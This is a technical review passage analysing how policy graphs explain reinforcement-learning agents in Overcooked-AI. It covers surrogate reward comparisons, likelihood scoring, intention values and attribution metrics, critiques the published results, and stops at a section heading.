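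The averages also hide a pattern across training. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the surrogates succeeded more than 80% of the time and the originals less than 80%. The originals were still earning poor rewards at 10,000 steps. Climent and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph generalises well. That may be right if the goal is to build a better agent, but it is worrying in an explanation, because a reader of the graph would think the original agent more competent than it is. *Policy graphs in action*, a 2023 demonstration paper, more confidently presents surrogates as accurate likenesses of the originals and treats the likeness as validation of the explanations, but the Cartpole correlations support a weaker claim.

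### Surrogates in the kitchen

In the 2024 study, which extends their work from 2022, Domènech i Vila and colleagues used the jointly trained agents on all five layouts. For each layout they built graphs from 1,500 episodes with four sets of predicates, ranging from no information about the partner to both what it holds and where it stands, and made a greedy and a stochastic version of each. They then ran the surrogates for 500 further episodes. The results depend heavily on the floor plan:

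- In Simple and Unident_s, the greedy surrogates consistently outscored the originals. The stochastic ones did not.
- In Random 1, which has narrow corridors, the greedy surrogates broke down, while the stochastic ones scored almost as well as the originals.
- In Random 0, where the left agent has to pass everything across the counter, the surrogates needed to know where the partner stood to get good results.
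- In Random 3, also a layout with corridors, knowing where the partner stood helped both versions. Even the greedy surrogates ran into a fair number of states that the graph did not contain, so 1,500 episodes had apparently not covered the layout well.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues attribute the greedy graphs' results to noise. A greedy graph can remove the original agent's erratic moves, but it can also remove something the agent needed. In corridors, an occasional random step may help two agents get out of each other's way, though the study doesn't test this. The researchers recommend stochastic graphs for producing explanations, although greedy ones earn more reward in two of the five layouts. That is sensible if the aim is to describe the agent, but it means they aren't choosing the graph by reward alone.

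Stochastic surrogates reach states missing from the graph more often than greedy ones do, because any unlikely action can lead to a state the original agent seldom visited. When a state is missing, the surrogate has to use a neighbouring node or act at random. Some of its lost reward may therefore come from these states rather than from the nodes that an explanation would use.

### Reward differences by discretiser

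Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues later reported ΔR for PPO1 and HPPO, using surrogates that sample their actions. The table shows their published values. The percentages in brackets, which are not in the paper, show the change relative to the original pair's reward.

| Layout | Agent | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | HPPO | −60.96 (−24%) | −34.66 (−14%) | −25.26 (−10%) | −7.36 (−3%) |
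| Simple | PPO1 | −19.39 (−5%) | −15.51 (−4%) | −7.76 (−2%) | −3.88 (−1%) |
| Random 0 | HPPO | −107.99 (−100%) | −107.99 (−100%) | 0.61 (+1%) | 8.61 (+8%) |
| Random 0 | PPO1 | −19.75 (−5%) | −15.80 (−4%) | −11.85 (−3%) | −19.75 (−5%) |
| Unident_s | HPPO | −13.02 (−13%) | −10.82 (−11%) | −13.22 (−13%) | −13.72 (−13%) |
| Unident_s | PPO1 | −7.58 (−1%) | −7.58 (−1%) | −7.58 (−1%) | −7.58 (−1%) |

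A negative percentage here means that the surrogate earned less than the original, which is the reverse of the formula. Under the formula, 22 of the 24 surrogates would have beaten their originals. HPPO and its partner earned 107.99 points in Random 0, so the surrogates with D1 and D2 would both have earned double that, to two decimal places, whereas they earned nothing if the sign is reversed.

HPPO's other values also support the reversal. Adding them to the original rewards gives 190.30, 216.60, 226.00 and 243.90 in Simple, 108.60 and 116.60 in Random 0, and 89.10, 91.30, 88.90 and 88.40 in Unident_s. All ten end in a zero, as they would if the surrogates' rewards had been recorded to one decimal place. Subtracting the published values instead gives numbers without this pattern, such as 312.22. The paper does not include this check, but the table almost certainly shows the surrogate's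 reward minus the original's.

#### When the reward collapses

In Simple, the losses shrink steadily as the discretiser includes more information about the partner, and HPPO's falls from 24% to 3%. Action entropy also falls, so the two metrics agree. They disagree in Random 0, where HPPO's action entropy is 1.57 bits with D2, which includes what the partner holds, and 1.65 bits with D3, which includes the partner's position. D2 gives the better graph by entropy, but its surrogate earns no reward, while the surrogate with D3 does as well as HPPO itself.

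D3 may help the surrogate either because HPPO watches where its partner is or because the partner's direction helps locate the surrogate itself in the room. In a kitchen with a counter down the middle, for example, the partner is always on the far side, and whether it is to the north-west or south-west depends partly on HPPO's own position. ΔR can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The zeros are odd, because a random agent in the same position, working with PPO2, earned 7.6 points, and PPO1's surrogate with D1 lost only 5% in the same layout. It is hard to see how an agent that samples from HPPO's own action frequencies could earn nothing in hundreds of episodes, unless it gets stuck early in every one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues don't explain the result, and their goal-based scores hardly differ between the discretisers in Random 0. Someone relying on ΔR would want to watch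 a few of these episodes first.

PPO1's modest losses there also seem to conflict with the earlier finding that surrogates in Random 0 need the partner's position. Both studies report the same mean reward (395.01) and standard deviation for the original pair, so the agents are presumably the same. The earlier finding may apply mainly to greedy surrogates, because Domènech i Vila and colleagues' examples of surrogates that improved with the partner's position include the greedy agents in Random 0 but not the stochastic ones.

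#### How small a gap means something

All twelve of PPO1's values are whole-number percentages of the pair's reward, which suggests that someone rounded the losses to the nearest percentage point before converting them to game points. A 1% loss could then be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, or about 4 to 11 points in Unident_s. That would explain why all four discretisers have the same value there, which means ΔR can't be used to choose between them.

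If each mean comes from 500 episodes and the surrogate's rewards vary as much as the original's, chance alone would typically shift the difference in Random 0 by about 3 points. PPO1's values for D3 and D4 differ by 8 points, some of which may be rounding, so they give little reason to prefer D3. HPPO's gain of 8.61 with D4 is nearly three times the typical shift, so that surrogate probably plays a little better than HPPO. By the argument behind ΔR, this is a bad sign, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that a surrogate with a higher reward may have captured a different policy.

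### The same reward from different behaviour

A large loss of reward shows that something is wrong with the surrogate, but the absence of a loss is much weaker evidence that the graph is right. In the traffic light example, the graph that isolates green merges yellow with red, so its surrogate goes down or right on nearly a third of yellow lights, where the original always goes left. Its ΔR is still 0 because this choice doesn't affect the reward. The error is acceptable if the explanation only has to account for rewarded moments, but not if a partner needs to know where the agent will be next.

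The random agent is a more extreme case, with surrogates that score within one point of the original in every published layout. This small gap is correct, since sampling from evenly spread frequencies reproduces a random agent very well. But a graph with a single node would do the same, so a ΔR near zero doesn't show that the predicates are related to the agent's behaviour.

Cooperation makes the problem worse because the partners share the reward. In Unident_s, the human-imitation agent does all the work. Replacing HPPO with its surrogate preserves 87% to 89% of the reward, whichever discretiser the surrogate uses, but the partner earned that reward. If HPPO did nothing that affected the soup, a surrogate that stayed idle and out of the way would have a ΔR of 0. The loss of 11 to 14 points is too large to put down to chance, so either HPPO contributes a little after all or its surrogate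 gets in the way, perhaps by misplacing onions.

When a random agent replaces PPO1 in Unident_s as a control, the pair's reward drops from 757.7 to 4.3. A surrogate that keeps 99% of the reward must therefore reproduce most of what PPO2 needs from its partner. HPPO has no such control because the random agent played only with PPO2. If the human-imitation agent also earned about 90 points with a random agent, the surrogate's 88 to 91 would be no evidence for the graph.

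The partner can also distort the comparison in the other direction. PPO1 and PPO2 learned together, and each has adapted to the other's behaviour. If a surrogate puts its onion down one tile away from the usual place, an adaptable partner will fetch it, but an inflexible one may stand and wait. The same error in the graph would reduce the reward by very different amounts depending on the partner.

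The test requires a working copy of the environment, the same partner and the reward function, so an auditor who has only recordings can build a policy graph but can't run its surrogate.

### Scoring the actions themselves

A more direct comparison needs only recordings. One can build the graph from some episodes and check how well it predicts the original agent's actions in the rest. The simplest score is the share of steps on which the graph would have picked the same action as the agent. Since this score doesn't involve the reward, it would expose the errors on yellow lights and apply equally to idle and busy agents.

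But when the original agent acts partly at random, picking graphs by agreement would favour those that make it look more consistent than it is. At the invented node, a surrogate with exactly the right probabilities agrees with the original 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 59.5% of the time. A greedy surrogate agrees 75% of the time because it always interacts, even though the original does not.

Likelihood avoids this problem. The score is the average of log₂ P(a|s) over the new steps, where a is the action the agent took. It is close to 0 when the graph gives those actions high probabilities, and becomes more negative as the probabilities fall. Over many steps, the agent's true action probabilities at a node score at least as high as any others. The always-interact graph would score very badly, because it gives a probability of 0 to a quarter of the agent's actions.

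With the sign reversed, this average is in bits and is directly comparable with action entropy. The invented node has an action entropy of 1.05 bits. Suppose that in the new episodes the agent interacts only 50% of the time, stays put 30% and moves up 20%. The average is then 0.50 × 0.415 + 0.30 × 2.737 + 0.20 × 3.322 = 1.69 bits per action, so the graph is much less informative than its entropy suggests. Entropy can't reveal this because it is calculated from the same counts as the graph.

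Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues name trajectory likelihood as a third static metric, next to entropy and the comparison of behaviour, but give no formula. Domènech i Vila and colleagues give one in their earlier study, averaging log P(s′,a|s) over the original agent's trajectories. This scores the prediction of the next node as well as the action. The graphs without information about the partner got the best scores, which the researchers attribute to those graphs' simpler picture of the world. As with world entropy, a coarser graph has an advantage because it has less to predict. Scoring only the actions would make the results comparable across discretisers, because all of them use the same six actions.

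Transitions missing from the graph also need a rule, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Domènech i Vila and colleagues give them the lowest log-probability found anywhere in the graph. This tends to be lenient towards fine discretisers, which usually lead to more unknown transitions but a smaller penalty for each. If the most visited node of a coarse graph has 50,000 visits, a transition that occurred once there has a probability of 1 in 50,000, so the penalty for an unknown transition is at least 15.6 bits. If no node in a finer graph has more than 5,000 visits, the penalty is at most 12.3 bits.

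Measuring agreement or likelihood can't replace running the surrogate, because both metrics start every prediction from a state that the original agent reached. When the surrogate plays, it has to continue from wherever its own mistakes lead. If it makes a mistake on one step in a hundred, it has less than a 2% chance of finishing a 400-step episode without one. Some mistakes will lead to states where the graph has few observations, and more mistakes will follow. Others will waste only one step. We can't tell which kind a mistake is without running the surrogate in the kitchen.

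## How an intention is computed from a policy graph

Even a policy graph that does well on all these tests can explain an action unhelpfully. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a cook who is asked why they put a pot on the hob. The cook would say that they are making pasta, but a method that only links actions to circumstances would answer that the pot was full of water and the hob was free.

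### Explaining actions by their ends

The psychologist Bertram Malle studies how people explain each other's behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues borrow his three kinds of explanation for intentional actions:

- A reason explanation gives the considerations on which somebody acted, usually a goal and how the action serves it. About three in four explanations are of this kind.
- A causal history explains where those reasons came from.
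- An enabling factor explains how the person managed to succeed.

Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference between reasons and their causal history with Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason is that he broke a window, because she could have had that thought when she decided to punish him. Her being a tyrant is part of the causal history, since she would hardly have thought, "I am a tyrant, so I should punish him."

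For a trained agent, the causal history includes the reward function. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave this aside and focus on reasons. They argue that explainees who suggested a goal themselves already know why an agent might have it.

The explainee writes down a goal the agent might have. The method treats this goal as a hypothesis, since it may be wrong, and uses the policy graph to calculate the probability that the agent will achieve it.

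### Desires

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call such a hypothesis a desire. It consists of a set of nodes, S_d, and an action, a_d, and the agent fulfils it by taking that action in one of those nodes. They test three desires in Overcooked-AI, all with "interact" as the action:

- Start cooking: the agent holds an onion and has an empty pot within reach.
- Cook: the agent holds an onion and has a pot within reach that already contains one or two.
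- Serve: the agent holds soup and has the service tile within reach.

In kitchens with several pots, each pot has its own versions of the first two desires. Keeping them separate shows whether an agent fills one pot before starting another, which is usually better because the full pot can cook while the agents fill the next one.

Other goals, such as keeping a pole upright or crossing a finishing line, need a different form, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect the method to extend to them. In their study of recorded driving, Montese and colleagues allow several actions to fulfil the same desire, so a car can let a pedestrian cross by braking or stopping. They also test desires that nobody would want a car to have, such as ignoring a stop sign.

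Two probabilities give a first check on a desire:

- P(s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(s), summed over the nodes in S_d, is the share of time in which the agent could fulfil the desire immediately.
- P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(a_d|s) · P(s) / P(s ∈ S_d), summed over the same nodes, is how often it then does so.

The agent can fulfil its desire to cook at the invented node from the onion example. It spent 200 of its 10,000 steps there and interacted with the pot in 150 of them. Suppose it can also cook at one other node, which it visited 100 times, interacting with the pot on 90 of those visits. The agent can then fulfil the desire in 3% of its steps (300 of 10,000), and it does so in 80% of those (240 of 300).

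That supports the hypothesis well, but it explains nothing about the other 97% of the time, when the agent is fetching onions, waiting or walking about. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Every agent they plotted could fulfil a desire immediately for only a very small share of the time.

The check can still rule out hypotheses. In Unident_s, PPO1 often put onions in pots but never served soup, and HPPO never reached a node where it could fulfil any of the three desires. The loss of 11 to 14 points by HPPO's surrogate there could not have been caused by missing onions or servings that HPPO would have contributed. The surrogate probably interfered with its partner in some way.

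### From desires to intention values

To cover the rest of the agent's time, the method looks ahead. The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that an agent in node s will go on to fulfil desire d:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) · P(a_d | last node of the path),

where the sum runs over all paths from s to a node in S_d that don't fulfil the desire on the way. The probability of a path is the product of P(a|s) · P(s′|a,s) over its steps. If s is already in S_d, the path with no steps counts too.

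Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues take their idea of intention from a 1990 paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. On this view, an agent intends something only if it can achieve it and is committed to doing so. In the graph, P(s′|a,s) represents what is possible, and P(a|s) represents what the agent tends to do.

There can be infinitely many paths, because an agent can wait or walk in circles for any length of time. The published algorithm therefore works backwards from the desire:

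1. Set the intention value of every node to 0.
2. For each node in S_d, add P(a_d|s) to its value. This amount is the first increment.
3. Find every node that can lead to this one in a single step. Multiply the increment by the probability of that step, and add the result to the earlier node's value.
4. Repeat step 3 from each of those earlier nodes, using the new increment.
5. Abandon a path as soon as its increment falls below a cut-off, ε, which is usually 0.0001.

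If the earlier node is itself in S_d, step 3 counts only the times when the agent did something other than a_d. Without this rule, a path could continue after the desire was fulfilled, and the total would be the expected number of fulfilments, which can be more than 1.

#### A worked example

Here is an invented graph with four nodes for an agent that may serve soup.

| Node | Situation | What happens next |
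|---|---|---|
| Dish | holds a dish, finished pot in front | 70% interacts, moves on to Soup; 20% stays; 10% gives up, moves on to Idle |
| Soup | holds soup, on its way to the service tile | 80% reaches Service; 20% blocked, remains in Soup |
| Service | holds soup, service tile in front | 90% interacts and serves; 10% stays |
| Idle | has left the serving to its partner | never returns to it |

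The algorithm starts at Service with an increment of 0.9. Service can lead to itself when the agent stays, which adds 0.09, then 0.009 and 0.0009. The next increment would be 0.00009, which is below the cut-off, so this loop stops at 0.9999. Soup also leads to Service, and its first increment is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Dish leads to Soup, so it receives 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.504.

That 0.504 is the probability of serving without any delay. The agent may also wait at the pot, be blocked on the way or pause at the service tile, and each combination of these delays adds a little to the probability. Adding all the increments above the cut-off brings the value of Dish to 0.874.

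Without the cut-off, there is no need to follow the paths at all. I_d(s) is then what mathematicians call a hitting probability, the chance that a random process ever reaches a target, and a set of linear equations gives it exactly:

- outside S_d, I_d(s) = Σ P(s′|s) · I_d(s′),
- inside S_d, I_d(s) = P(a_d|s) + Σ P(s′, a ≠ a_d | s) · I_d(s′).

In the example, I(Service) = 0.9 + 0.1 · I(Service), so I(Service) = 1. Similarly, I(Soup) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 · I(Soup), so I(Soup) = 1. The equation for Idle is I(Idle) = I(Idle), which any value satisfies, and the correct choice in such cases is the smallest non-negative solution, 0. So I(Dish) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 · I(Dish) + 0.1 × 0, which gives I(Dish) = 0.875. The cut-off changed this value by about 0.001.

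#### Ability and willingness

The value of 0.875 for Dish doesn't show why the agent sometimes fails. Here the agent gives up, but the value would be the same if it always tried to serve and the partner took the soup first in one case out of eight. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a second metric, the potential intention, which is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action with the desire in mind. In the example it is 1 for Dish, so the missing 0.125 is due to the agent's choices. If the partner caused the failures instead, the potential intention would also be 0.875.

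*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a similar comparison to define intention. An agent with perfect knowledge intends to reach a set of states only if, from every starting state, no other policy would give it a higher probability of getting there. Under this definition, an agent that gives up on serving one time in ten doesn't intend to serve at all. The definition would be too strict for the Overcooked-AI agents, which all play imperfectly.

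### What, why and how

Intention values can be used to answer three kinds of question. One is "What do you intend to do in this node?" The answer lists the desires whose intention values reach the commitment threshold, a minimum that the explainee chooses.

For "Why do you take this action here?", the method checks each of those desires and calculates how much the action is expected to raise its value:

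Σ P(s′|a,s) · I_d(s′) − I_d(s).

In Dish, interacting leads to Soup, so the expected rise in value is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125. Staying changes nothing, and giving up lowers the value by 0.875. The agent therefore interacts to get closer to serving soup. The formula needs an exception for the action that fulfils the desire. Delivering the soup leaves the agent's hands empty, so the value in the next node may well be lower even though the agent has achieved its goal.

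Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also allow for gambles, such as buying a lottery ticket in order to win even though most buyers lose money. If the expected rise in value isn't positive, the method reports the probability that the action raises the value, and the average value when it does. If neither number is convincing, the action counts as unintentional with respect to the chosen desires.

#### An agent that never hesitates

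The three changes in Dish average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Interacting raises the intention value by 0.125 and happens 70% of the time, which adds 0.0875 to the average. Giving up lowers the value by 0.875 and happens 10% of the time, which subtracts the same amount. The changes average to zero in every node outside S_d because the exact intention value is already an average over the agent's own actions, so an action can raise it only if the agent sometimes takes another action that lowers it.

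If the agent instead always interacts, the value of Dish is 1, the value of Soup is still 1, and the expected rise is 0. By this measure, the best possible cook in a predictable kitchen would never have a reason for any action. Neither of the papers that present the method discusses this. A small rise can mean either that the action is irrelevant to the desire or that the agent was almost certain to take it.

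Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that an explainee ask the "why" question about two actions in the same node and compare the answers. This would help, but the graph has no information about actions the agent never took in that node, so the comparison isn't possible if the agent always takes the same action there.

#### Describing the route

The question "How do you plan to fulfil this desire?" has two possible answers. For the optimistic answer, the algorithm starts at the current node and repeatedly moves to the next node with the highest intention value until it reaches a node in S_d. It then lists the actions and the predicates that change along the way. In the example, the cut-off happens to keep the algorithm from getting stuck. Soup and Service both have an exact intention value of 1, so the algorithm could otherwise stay in Soup for ever, but the cut-off makes the value of Service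 slightly higher (0.9999 against 0.9997), and the route leads there.

The alternative is to sample many routes using the agent's probabilities. A route fails if the intention value drops below the commitment threshold, and succeeds if it reaches S_d. This shows what can go wrong, but the share of successes may not equal the intention value, because the agent may reach S_d and then not take the required action.

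### Waiting for the green light

The traffic-light example shows how much the cut-off can matter. The agent always goes up on green, which appears 5% of the time, and its actions don't affect the colours. Suppose the explainee proposes the desire to go up on green. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect the graph that isolates green to score better on intention metrics than the one that isolates red, but they don't calculate any values. The values below assume that each colour is drawn independently and that ε is 0.0001. In the graph that merges yellow and green, the desire must apply to the whole merged node.

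| Graph | P(a_d given S_d) | Exact value on red | Value on red with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green isolated, yellow and red merged | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Red isolated, yellow and green merged | 0.09 | 1 | 0.37 |
| All three colours separate | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |

The exact value is 1 everywhere because a green light always comes eventually, and the agent goes up when it does. This makes some sense, since a driver waiting at a red light does intend to drive on when it changes. But an agent that went up on only one green light in a hundred would also have a value of 1, because it would have as many chances as it needed. Going up on any particular green light wouldn't change the exact value, since another green light would always follow.

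The definition in *Towards Responsible AI* has a similar problem if the goal is for the light to turn green. No policy changes the probability of that happening, so every policy achieves the maximum probability, and even an agent that acts at random counts as intending it.

#### A hidden time limit

With the cut-off, the graphs at first appear to be in the expected order. The graph that isolates green has a value of 0.998 on red, against 0.37 for the one that isolates red. But the graph that keeps all three colours separate also has a value of 0.37, although it describes the agent perfectly. The difference comes from how the algorithm divides its increments.

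When yellow and red share a node, the only way to wait for green is to remain in that node. The first increment is 0.05, and each later one is 0.95 times the one before. The increments stay above 0.0001 for 122 steps, so the intention value is their sum, 1 − 0.95¹²² = 0.998.

When yellow and red are separate, each step of waiting can happen on either colour. There are four possible routes over two steps and eight over three, and each route has its own small increment. After about nine steps, almost every increment is below the cut-off, even though their sum is still large, so the value is roughly 1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37. The graph that merges yellow and green divides its routes between two nodes in the same way.

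The cut-off therefore acts as a time limit that depends on the graph. A discretiser with more predicates usually gives each node more possible successors, which shortens the limit and lowers the intention values even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. An explainee with a commitment threshold of 0.5 would attribute the desire to go up on green to the agent at every moment in one of the accurate graphs, but only during green lights in the other.

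A time limit is probably desirable, because Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe intentions as desires they expect the agent to accomplish "soon". Their definition contains no deadline, and it would be better to state one explicitly. With a deadline of 20 steps after a red light, the probability that the agent goes up on green is 0.64 in all three graphs. Another solution is to add up the increments that reach a node after the same number of steps and compare each sum with ε, which gives about 0.998 in all three.

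#### What the "why" question adds

Asking the "why" question partly resolves the traffic light problem. On red, the agent goes left, down or right. With exact values, none of these actions raises the probability of going up on green, so the desire to go up on green can't be the reason for them. The agent can be said to intend to go up later, but its current action is unrelated to that intention.

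The test for gambles needs a strict inequality. As published, it counts a next node if its intention value is greater than *or equal to* the current node's. On red, all the exact values are equal, so every action would pass with 100% probability.

The cut-off also creates small, spurious rises. It removes more from nodes that are further from fulfilling the desire, so the value tends to increase just because time passes. In the graph that keeps the colours separate, each action on red seems to raise the value by about 0.03. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept any positive expected rise as a sufficient reason for an action, so an explainee with a low enough commitment threshold would be told that the agent went left on red in order to go up on green. Asking about going right would expose the mistake, because that action has exactly the same rise.

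### Why HPPO hesitates with a dish

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues demonstrate the three questions on HPPO, the agent trained to work with the human-imitation agent, in the cramped kitchen called Simple. They chose a fairly common node, state 11. HPPO is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its partner is to the south-west. The graph includes both what the partner holds and where it stands. With a commitment threshold of 0.5, the answers are:

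- What: HPPO intends to serve, with an intention value of 0.505.
- Why interact: this raises the intention to serve by 0.08.
- How: interact to collect the soup, go right, go down, and interact to serve it.

An explainee with a threshold of 0.51 would have got no answer to the "what" or "why" question, which is surprising for an agent that has a dish in its hands and soup in front of it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute this to the partner. When the partner is to the south-west, it is close to the dishes and often picks one up. If HPPO then takes the soup, the partner is left holding a dish it can't use and stops cooking. They say HPPO therefore abandons the serving 49.5% of the time and lets its partner do it.

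Their earlier paper includes a similar example from the same kitchen, state 84, in which HPPO also has a dish in its hands and finished soup in front of it, but the graph has no information about the partner. The intention to serve there is 0.82, and interacting has a 99% chance of raising it, by an expected 0.01. This fits their account, because state 84 averages over all the places where the partner might be, while state 11 covers only one, in which HPPO is more likely to hold back.

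But the 49.5% is 1 − 0.505, and the paper reports no separate count of how often HPPO left the soup to its partner. The figure includes every other way of failing to serve, and probably also many servings that came too late for the algorithm to count. In Simple, HPPO does most of the serving, and the pair delivers several soups in a typical episode. HPPO will usually serve another soup eventually, so its exact intention value should be close to 1 in almost every node. A value of 0.505 makes more sense as the probability of serving soon.

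This also complicates the comparison between the two states. The graph for state 11 has more predicates, so its hidden time limit is probably shorter, and some of the drop from 0.82 to 0.505 may be due to that limit rather than the partner. Some of the 0.08 rise may also come from the cut-off. Solving the equations for both graphs with the same explicit deadline would show how much of the difference remains.

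The published route may have been carried over from the simpler graph, because its intention values after each step (0.82, 0.89 and 1) and all its changes of predicates are identical to those in the earlier paper's answer for state 84. None of the changes is to the partner's position or what it holds, although the graph for state 11 records both. However, one event in the route does depend on the partner. As HPPO steps down towards the service tile with the soup, the empty pot behind it receives an onion, which only the partner could have put there.

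## Scoring the intentions: how often they are attributed and how often fulfilled

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues judge how well a set of desires explains everything an agent does by combining the intention values of all the nodes into two scores. The first measures how much of the agent's time the desires account for, and the second measures how likely the agent is to fulfil a desire when it intends to. Both scores depend on the commitment threshold, C, the lowest intention value at which the explainee accepts that the agent intends to fulfil a desire.

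The method ignores any intention value below a threshold C, which the explainee can set to any value above 0 and up to 1. The 2025 paper by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describes C as the explainee's scepticism. Without a threshold, almost every node with a path to the service tile would have some intention to serve, and people can easily read too much into a value of 0.1.

Let S(I_d) be the set of nodes where I_d(s) ≥ C. Then

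- the attributed intention probability is Σ P(s), summed over the nodes in S(I_d),
- the expected intention is Σ I_d(s) · P(s) / Σ P(s), with both sums over the same nodes.

The attributed intention probability is the share of time the agent spends in nodes where the explainee attributes the intention to it. It measures interpretability, because at any other time the desire cannot be used to explain why the agent is acting. The expected intention is the average intention value over those nodes, and it measures reliability. Raising the threshold C removes the nodes with the lowest values, so the attributed intention probability can only fall or stay the same, and the expected intention can only rise or stay the same.

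### A calculation at two thresholds

Suppose a graph has five nodes, and the explainee proposes that the agent wants to serve and to cook. All the values here are invented.

| Situation | P(s) | Intention to serve | Intention to cook | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying soup | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Holding a dish, soup ready | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Waiting for the soup to cook | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
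| Carrying an onion | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Standing idle | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With C = 0.5, the intention to serve is high enough to be attributed in the top three nodes. The attributed intention probability is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.50, and the expected intention is (0.095 + 0.080 + 0.165) / 0.50 = 0.68. With C = 0.75, the waiting node drops out, so the attributed intention probability falls to 0.20 and the expected intention rises to 0.88. The more sceptical explainee gets an answer less than half as often, but the answer is right more often.

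To score all the desires together, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add an artificial desire called "Any", whose value in each node is the largest value of any real desire there, I_Any(s) = max_d I_d(s). In the example, "Any" scores 0.70 for attribution and 0.74 for fulfilment with C = 0.5, and 0.40 and 0.89 with C = 0.75.

Taking the largest value is cautious, because the probability that the agent fulfils at least one desire is at least that high and can be much higher. Suppose an agent with an onion stands between two pots and has a 0.48 probability of soon using one and a 0.48 probability of using the other. With C = 0.5, it has no intention, although the probability that it will cook is 0.96. If the explainee had written a single desire to cook in either pot, the value would be 0.96. The score therefore depends on how finely the explainee divides the goals, and the Overcooked-AI studies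 use a separate desire for each pot.

#### The curve and its area

No value of C is right for everyone, so the papers also plot the two scores against each other as C varies. On the example's "Any" curve, raising C from near 0 to 0.95 lowers the attributed share from 1.00 to 0.10 and raises the expected intention from 0.64 to 0.95. In the 2025 paper, the area under the curve represents the agent's explainability. Joining the example's points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.82.

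This plot is modelled on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how many true cases a yes-or-no test detects for a given rate of false alarms. But an ROC curve compares a test's results with what turned out to be true, whereas both scores here come from the policy graph. The intention curve also has no reference value like the area of 0.5 that tossing a coin gives under an ROC curve, so one has to plot a random agent for comparison. The area under the intention curve can't exceed the share of time in which the agent has an intention value above zero, so an agent that is nowhere near any of the desires for most of an episode will have a small area, however dependable it is the rest of the time.

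### Servers, cooks and the random agent

The main results use C = 0.5 and D1, the discretiser without information about the partner. PPO1 in Random 0 has the best published pair of scores. It has an attributed intention 77% of the time, and fulfils it with a probability of 91%. (Its partner there can reach neither the pots nor the service tile, so these desires explain none of its behaviour.)

In Simple, PPO1 and HPPO mostly serve, while their partners mostly cook. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report very high expected intention for all of them, but the two servers have an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. Their explanation is that the servers appear to stand idle the rest of the time.

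PPO1's 15% in Simple and 77% in Random 0 may differ mostly because it fulfils desires more often in Random 0. If one soup brings 37 points, PPO1 in Simple serves about 10.5 soups in 400 steps, or one every 38 steps, and 15% of 38 is about six steps. In Random 0, PPO1 has to put in all three onions as well as serve, so it fulfils a desire about every nine steps, and 77% of that is about seven steps. In both kitchens, the method seems to attribute an intention for roughly the last six or seven steps before each fulfilment. This calculation is not in the papers.

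The likely cause is a hidden time limit created by the algorithm's cut-off of 0.0001. PPO1's graph in Simple has a state entropy of 2.13 bits, so the probability of a typical path shrinks by a factor of about 4.4 with every step and reaches 0.0001 after about six steps. The real limit is probably a little longer, because different actions that lead to the same node share an increment. If a server waits 20 steps for soup to cook, serving is beyond this limit for most of the wait, even if the server always serves the soup in the end. The 15% therefore probably measures how much of the time PPO1 is close to serving, and is weak evidence of whether it has any purpose while it waits.

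The random agent in Simple also has a high expected intention, but only in nodes where it spends less than 0.1% of its time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain that in a few states, random actions eventually fulfil a desire. The area under the agent's curve is very low in every layout. The reliability score can therefore mislead when quoted alone.

### When the curves and the surrogates disagree

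The curves are also meant to help a designer choose a discretiser. For HPPO in Random 0, the curves for the four discretisers hardly differ, even though surrogates that ignore the partner's position scored nothing there and those that include it did as well as HPPO. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this similarity unexpected but don't investigate it.

One possible reason is that the intention scores are computed entirely from the graph. When the algorithm computes the probability of serving, the graph's own world model supplies each next node. A surrogate has to act in the real kitchen, where a misleading graph can get it stuck. The zero rewards may have another cause, but if a graph can't sustain a single serving in the kitchen, the intention scores should reflect that but don't.

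The disagreement is more direct in Simple. The paper prefers D1 and D2 for HPPO based on the curves, but the surrogate with D4 comes much closer to the original's reward than the surrogate with D1. The cut-off may also contribute, since its time limit is probably shorter with D4. The curves clearly favour extra information only in Random 1, a layout with narrow corridors, where the discretisers that record what the partner holds do better, especially with a high threshold.

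### Reliability has a floor

The expected intention averages only values of at least C, so it cannot fall below C. With C = 0.5, scores range from 0.5 to 1, and with C = 0.9, every agent with at least one attributed node scores at least 0.9. This minimum accounts for part of the random agent's apparent reliability.

A second problem is that the metric uses the same counts to decide where the agent has an intention and to estimate how likely it is to fulfil it. In rarely visited nodes, this selects estimates that are high by chance. Suppose the random agent reaches the service tile with soup in a node that occurs only once in the recordings. The chance that it interacts is one in six. If it does, the graph gives the node an intention value of 1. Otherwise, the value is probably below the threshold and the node is excluded from the score. The expected intention averaged over the nodes that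 remain is therefore close to 1, although the agent would serve immediately on only one in six return visits. The random agent's attributed nodes cover fewer than 600 of at most 600,000 recorded steps, so some of its high score could easily come from such luck.

As with action entropy, a discretiser so fine that no node recurs gets a perfect score for expected intention. Each node's intention value is then 1 if the agent fulfilled the desire later in that episode and 0 if it didn't, so the expected intention is 1 for any value of C. The attributed intention probability is then the share of time before the last fulfilment in each episode.

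### Desires that are too easy

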